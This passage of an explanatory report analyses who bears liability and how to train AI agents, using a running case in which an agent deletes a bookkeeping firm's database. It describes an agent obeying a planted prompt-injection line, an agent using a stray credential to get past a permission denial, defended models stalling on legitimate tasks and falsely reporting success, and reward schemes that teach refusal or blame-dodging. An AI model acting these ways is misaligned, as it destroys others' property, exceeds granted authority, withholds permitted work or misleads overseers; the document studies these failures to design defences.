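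Ordinary business policies may not cover the bookkeepers' loss. Standard American general liability insurance doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so the manager and deployer would need cyber or professional liability cover. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. A small deployer that overlooked the exclusions could owe $100,000 without insurance to cover it.

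If the bookkeepers have their own cyber insurance, their insurer pays for the restoration, usually minus a deductible, and takes over their claim against the deployer and the developer. The insurer then needs the interaction log and the re-runs to prove what the bookkeepers would have had to prove.

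## What the attribution implies for training the model

The bookkeepers lose the same database in all three versions, but a developer would have to teach its model something different in each case to prevent another loss. The table lists a training target for each version, which is the behaviour that training should reward or demonstrate in that kind of situation. It also lists the fault that training could introduce by going too far.

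| Version | Training target | Result of going too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: reckless order | Ask about anything that looks like somebody else's, leave it alone without an answer, and delete the rest | Questioning or refusing ordinary deletions |
| 2: planted line | Use the document's facts, such as its date, and ignore its command | Ignoring documents that explain how to do the job |
| 3: missing permission | Stop, report what is missing, and carry on with the other folders | Giving up at every error message |

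### One penalty for three mistakes

Developers teach agents much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the running example, the crudest approach would be to subtract points whenever an attempt ends with the database gone.

All three bad runs contain a delete command. If nothing else affects the score, an agent can avoid learning to tell the situations apart by never deleting anything, and it will score as well as one that clears out the tenant folders and leaves the database intact.

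A reward for finishing the job helps, though it may not be enough. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for completing a clear-out, loses 10 for deleting the database, and gets 0 for doing nothing. If it always completes the clear-out but also deletes the database in a fraction *q* of its runs, its average score is 1 − 10*q*. An agent that starts training with *q* at 0.3 averages −2, so it immediately scores higher if it stops deleting anything. It could eventually average almost 1 point a run by learning to recognise the dangerous cases, but once it stops deleting, it no longer produces the runs it could learn from.

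In version 1, the outcome also doesn't show what the agent did wrong, because the agent should have carried out the same order if the drive had held only the manager's files. The developer therefore has to score what happened before the deletion, such as whether the agent went ahead despite a folder with another firm's name on it, followed instructions in a document, or searched for a credential. The developer can get that information from the interaction log and the attribution tests.

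### Ranking the sources of instruction

For version 2, model developers start by ranking the sources that can instruct a model. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first edition of OpenAI's published rules for its models, gives the order as platform (OpenAI itself), developer (the business building on the model, here called the deployer), user and tool. The model was to treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information. In the next major version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, untrusted text ranked last, below even OpenAI's default guidelines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that every rule and instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to settle conflicts.

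Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar but looser order: Anthropic, then operators (its word for deployers), then users. Documents, search results and tool outputs have no authority of their own, and the model should treat instructions in them "as information rather than as commands". If a user shares an e-mail that contains instructions, the model should note them and do what the user wants.

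A ranking of sources affects behaviour only once a developer has trained the model on conflicts in which the higher-ranked source wins. After that training, the ranking deals with the conflict between the manager and the planted line. It helps little in version 1, where the order came from someone entitled to give orders, or in version 3, where no text told the agent to use the credential.

### What it costs to distrust tool results

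Preference training targets injection more directly. The model receives a context that contains a planted instruction, along with two possible responses. The preferred one continues the user's task and the rejected one obeys the planted line. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(*w*)/π₀(*w*) − log π(*r*)/π₀(*r*) ] )

where *w* is the preferred response, *r* is the rejected one, π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap counts.

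This formula depends only on how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of the rejected response falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The preferred response goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, so training has succeeded by this measure, even though the model is now half as likely to give the preferred response.

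*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models with this kind of training sometimes fail to finish legitimate tasks. In one test, a user wanted an agent to change an account password, which required a code that a tool sent by e-mail. The original model read the code and changed the password. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish without help.

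Dhouib and colleagues give seven such tasks for Gemma 4 12B, an open model. The original model completed all seven. After preference training with a method called SecAlign++, it left four unfinished. After training on fixed example answers, it left all seven unfinished and in several cases reported success anyway. The researchers acknowledge that these examples show that the failure occurs but not how often. They attribute it to training that keeps pushing the model away from orders in tool outputs and gives it little practice in acting on legitimate guidance found there. In the running case, an agent trained this way might read the landlord's own retention policy on the drive and still ask the manager how long to keep a lease.

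### RAISED

Dhouib and colleagues' own method, RAISED, tries to remove the effect of planted text and leave everything else alone. It has two stages.

In the first stage, a frozen copy of the model writes small practice environments, each with records, working tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the task was completed. The prompts favour tasks in which a tool result reveals a necessary next step. The same model then attempts each task, and the software keeps only runs that pass the check. Finally, the model writes attack instructions to insert into the tool results, without seeing the user's request. This yields 10,000 training runs for each model.

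In the second stage, a trainable copy goes through these runs, half of them with the planted instructions inserted. At each token, training pushes its predictions towards those the frozen copy made on the clean run:

loss = Σᵢ KL( *q*ᵢ ‖ *p*( · | *h*′ᵢ ) )

Here *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for the next token on the clean run, *p* is the trainable copy's, and *h*′ᵢ is the text so far, with or without the planted instruction. KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Training therefore aims for an agent that acts the same with or without the planted instruction, so that the instruction is no longer a but-for cause of anything the agent does.

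The table shows Gemma's results in percent. AgentDyn is a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks in which outside text can contain instructions that the agent should follow.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks done, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks done under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
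| None | 39.5 | 84.5 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter on tool results | 16.1 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 37.9 | 60.0 |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.0 | 45.6 |
| RAISED | 1.0 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 60.0 |

SecAlign++ and RAISED stop almost the same share of attacks, but the model trained with SecAlign++ loses about a quarter of the ordinary AgentDyn tasks the original model could do. On Nemotron 3 Nano, another open model, RAISED cut attack success on AgentDojo from 11.7 to 0.5 percent, and SecAlign++ cut it to 4.0 percent.

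The advantage nearly disappears on a model that was already robust. RAISED cut Qwen3.8-27B's attack success on AgentDojo from 5.8 to 0.9 percent. A much simpler measure, which puts markers around each tool result and tells the model not to obey anything between them, achieved the same reduction. The model also completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks that way. SecAlign++ did not reduce Qwen's usefulness on either benchmark. How much usefulness a model loses by distrusting tool results evidently depends on the model.

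RAISED also has limits that matter in the running case. Its tests used attacks written in advance, not ones that adapt to the defence. The model writing the training attacks couldn't see the user's request, so it may have produced few of the task-like orders that Gong and colleagues found hardest to resist. RAISED also trains a copy of the model to behave as the original does on clean text, so the copy keeps the original's mistakes. If the original would delete the database in 2 percent of runs without any planted line, the copy should do so too. The method does not help against the reckless order or the stray credential, and Dhouib and colleagues do not offer it as a substitute for restricting an agent's access.

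### ToolHazard

Training by reward needs many environments in which an agent can be attacked safely, and building them by hand is slow. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models build them. Starting from existing lists of tasks, a model plans the records, rules and tools and writes the program that runs them. Two other agents test the result. An attacker agent then finds a text field that an outsider could write to and that the target agent will read during ordinary work, and plants an instruction there. This produced 60 environments for training and 28 more for testing.

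The score for each run is

*R* = *R*(task) − *R*(injected)

where *R*(task) measures whether the agent completed the user's request and *R*(injected) whether it carried out the planted instruction.

| What the agent did | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Finished the task and ignored the planted line | 1 |
| Did nothing | 0 |
| Finished the task and obeyed the planted line | 0 |
| Obeyed the planted line and didn't finish the task | −1 |

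Under this score, an agent never does better by giving up. If it finishes every task and obeys the planted line in a fraction *q* of its runs, it averages 1 − *q*, which is never below zero. This avoids the trap that the ten-point penalty created. But clearing out the tenant files and destroying the database scores the same as doing nothing, which is far too lenient for a $100,000 loss. A developer could perhaps start with a light penalty and raise it as the agent gets better at recognising attacks.

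Mou and colleagues first trained two small models on successful ordinary runs, then used the score to train them on runs with attacks. For Qwen3-8B, the two stages together cut attack success from 36.1 to 18.1 percent on ToolHazard's own test and from 29.2 to 18.3 percent on AgentDojo. The model also completed more of the users' tasks on both. The first stage alone had lowered attack success to 22.5 percent on ToolHazard's test but had barely lowered it on AgentDojo. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the first stage raised attack success on ToolHazard's test from 25.1 to 29.9 percent, since a model that gets better at carrying out instructions can also get better at carrying out an attacker's. The attack training then brought it down to 22.8 percent.

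The approach could be extended to the other two versions, although Mou and colleagues did not try it. For version 3, a developer could generate pairs of environments that differ only in whether the standing instructions give the agent the credential for this job. The developer would reward the agent for using the credential if it had been given one, and for stopping and reporting if it had merely found one. For version 1, each pair would be two shared drives, one with a folder that visibly belongs to someone else and one without. Scoring only the finished task is dangerous. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in partly to training that had rewarded improperly obtained answers.

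### The responsibility rules developers already write

The constitution and the Model Spec also contain rules about who is responsible for harm, and some of them closely resemble tort law. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training to generate examples and rank responses.

Anthropic generally holds acts that nobody requested to a higher standard than acts on instruction. In its example, a financial adviser who moves clients' money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does it on the clients' orders. Tort law gives a similar result in the running case, where the manager is responsible for the reckless order and the developer may be responsible for the use of the stray credential. But obeying orders is a weaker excuse in court, where an employee who destroys a stranger's property because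 the boss said so may be liable for conversion along with the boss. Anthropic also doesn't want the model to cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked. This limit is close to the training target for version 1.

The constitution also treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future burglar. Tort law gives this distinction less weight. Anthropic uses the term "proximate cause" to distinguish harm the model does itself from harm it helps a person do, but the legal term covers much more, including the deployer's loose permissions in version 2.

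When someone lies to a model to get its help, Anthropic holds that at least part of the responsibility shifts to the liar, and that the model behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of what it has been told. Jurors would probably agree with both points. But Anthropic also asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. This asks the model to consider foreseeable harm as a developer would, even within a single conversation. Even if the liar deserves all the blame for one incident, a developer that can predict how many users will lie still has good reason to change the model's response.

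Anthropic's guidance differs most from tort law on refusals. It tells the model never to assume that an unhelpful response is safe, and it lists unnecessary check-ins on simple agent tasks as a fault. A tort claim needs an injured plaintiff, and an agent that refuses to clear out a drive doesn't injure a third party. If a developer corrected its model only in response to lawsuits, the model would refuse too much.

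OpenAI's rules put less emphasis on who caused a harm than on what went wrong. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) sorted harm into wrong goals, errors in carrying out a task, and harmful instructions, categories that resemble the three versions of the running case. For errors, it told the model to control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. For harmful instructions, it generally favoured obedience, except in listed categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

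OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current edition on 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Harm minimisation includes taking account of the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The wording resembles that of negligence law and may come from it. But a model can foresee only what the text of one run suggests, whereas a court asks what the company should have foreseen from all its runs and tests.

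Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the new edition also revises the guidance on controlling side effects and telling users about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The running case becomes difficult when the database is in a file called "backup_07" and nothing on the drive shows whose it is.

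Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Model Spec, including its guidance on tone, compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent.

### Blame shares as training weights

If training should reflect who was responsible, it might seem natural to set penalties by legal shares of fault. In version 2 above, a hypothetical jury assigned 50 percent of the fault to the attacker and 25 percent to the developer. Based on its own share, the developer could apply a quarter of the full penalty when its model obeyed a planted instruction.

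Penalizing the model for only its share of a loss would teach it to take too little care. Suppose that checking who owns an unfamiliar file costs $20 in delay and lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss by 1 in 2,000. The check saves $50 on average, more than it costs, so the model should learn it. If the penalty covers only a quarter of the loss, the check appears to save $12.50, less than it costs, and training would discourage it. A fixed split of the loss creates the same problem for companies deciding how much care to take.

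The shares also depend on facts that have nothing to do with the model and should not affect its resistance to injection. Some states leave the attacker out of the division, which would raise the developer's share to 50 percent. The check would then appear to save $25, and the model would learn to make it. A more vicious attacker would take a larger share and so reduce the correction, even if the planted line and the model's response were identical.

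Training a model to minimise its own blame causes a different problem. If the manager approves a deletion, much of the responsibility for it moves to the manager. An agent rewarded for avoiding blame would ask for approval of every deletion in the clear-out, even though so many questions would do more harm than good and the manager would soon stop reading them. The agent might also learn to phrase each question so that a "yes" covered as much as possible. Or it could avoid blame by refusing to delete anything.

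There is still a good case for making training sensitive to responsibility. A model can't always prevent the harm it does. If an outsider forges a label so well that any careful human assistant would have deleted the database, a full penalty for that run would teach the model to distrust accurate labels. It would then ask more questions in honest cases without getting any better at spotting forgeries. A model that treated every misuse of its help as its own wrongdoing would also refuse to explain how locks work. Teaching a model reasons may also prepare it for new situations better than giving it lists of forbidden acts. OpenAI gives this as a motive for its October revision, saying that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

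These arguments support using responsibility to choose the training target. They don't support reducing the correction because somebody else was also at fault. The more useful measure is the harm the model could have avoided:

avoidable harm = [ *P*(harm | this model) − *P*(harm | target behaviour) ] × loss

In version 2, the developer's model deletes the database in 80 of 100 runs. If the target behaviour is that of the reference model, which deletes it in 5, the avoidable harm is $75,000 for each run that contains the planted line. In version 3, with 30 deletions in 100 runs against 3, the avoidable harm is $27,000. With the perfect forgery it is zero, because the target behaviour would have led to the same deletion. The formula doesn't include the attacker's share. The developer then has to weigh the avoidable harm against any usefulness lost through the correction, and consider how often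 such runs occur.

The measure depends on a choice of comparison, which is also the weakness of the claim that "the model caused it". A developer that picks an undemanding target will find that its model has little to learn. But choosing the target raises the question of what the model ought to do, which a developer should be debating when it designs training.

### Whether training can teach authority at all

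Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training is the wrong place to solve this problem.

1. When a model writes something defamatory, the harm is in the text. A model can learn to recognise such text, and refusing to write it prevents the harm.
2. When an agent acts, the harm lies in the relation between the authority the action uses, auth(*a*), and the authority the user granted, *A*. The action goes too far if auth(*a*) ⊄ *A*, that is, if it uses any authority outside the grant. A command to delete a database reads the same either way.
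3. The model's input contains neither *A* nor a dependable record of who supplied each instruction.
4. Training can therefore teach only surface signs of danger, such as suspicious words.
5. The check belongs outside the model, in the program that executes its actions. That program should hold a record of *A*, compare each proposed action with it, and then permit the action, narrow it or ask a human.

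The evidence comes from three earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist injection encountered a planted request to "demonstrate" an account-deletion feature on a real user. It carried out attacks of this kind 78 percent of the time, while the original model refused the request. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47 to 77 percent of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3 percent for the original. Models without this training tend to take more authority than they need, partly because a powerful tool often requires fewer details than a limited one. Even leading models kept to the least authority necessary in under 15 percent of requests.

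Li and Zhao therefore want to replace scores based on refusals with three separate questions: whether the action accomplished what the user intended, whether it stayed within the grant, and whether it was free of control by injected content. This is a clear improvement, because a successful clear-out would pass a refusal test whether it had access to the whole storage service or only to the tenant folders.

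Li and Zhao's claim that training can't teach this goes too far. During training, the developer knows which text it planted, even if the model will never have that information in use. RAISED uses this knowledge, and on AgentDyn it stopped nearly all the attacks while the model still followed legitimate instructions from the same sources. Li and Zhao could answer that the attacks were fixed in advance, so the model may still have learned surface signs. Tests with attackers who adapt would help settle this.

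The model's input also contains more information about authority than they acknowledge. In version 3, the agent received a message that it lacked permission to delete the database. A deployer can also state a job's limits in the standing instructions. An attacker can forge text like this, so the model shouldn't make the final decision about what is authorized, but a model that ignores a genuine denial of permission has failed at something it could have learned.

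Version 3 also shows how a check at the point of action can fail. The missing permission stopped the agent only until it presented the stray credential, which the storage service accepted because it had no record of what the manager had asked for. Outside enforcement works only if every route to the database passes through a program that checks requests against the grant. In version 1 the grant itself was the problem, because the manager had authorised deleting everything on the drive. Li and Zhao list specifying *A* for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem, and "clear out old tenant files" is a fair example because somebody still has to judge which files are old and which belong to a tenant.

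Their most doubtful proposal is to treat outside enforcement as a reason to remove the model's own defences. Suppose that the planted line appears in 1,000 runs, and that the original model obeys it in 800 and a trained model in 50. If the two defences fail independently, an outside check that catches 95 percent of forbidden deletions would let through 40 from the original model and two or three from the trained one. They may not fail independently, since an order that closely resembles the task could get past both. But the case for dropping the training depends on it making agents less useful or more dangerous, and the RAISED results suggest that it needn't.

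This disagreement could affect who pays the bookkeepers. If Li and Zhao were right that no training could teach a model to respect authority, the bookkeepers would struggle to identify a reasonable alternative model in version 2 or version 3. Their claims against the developer would tend to fail, and the deployer, who controls the point of action, would bear more of the loss. Results like those for RAISED are evidence that a better model was feasible, at least for planted text and from October 2026 onwards.
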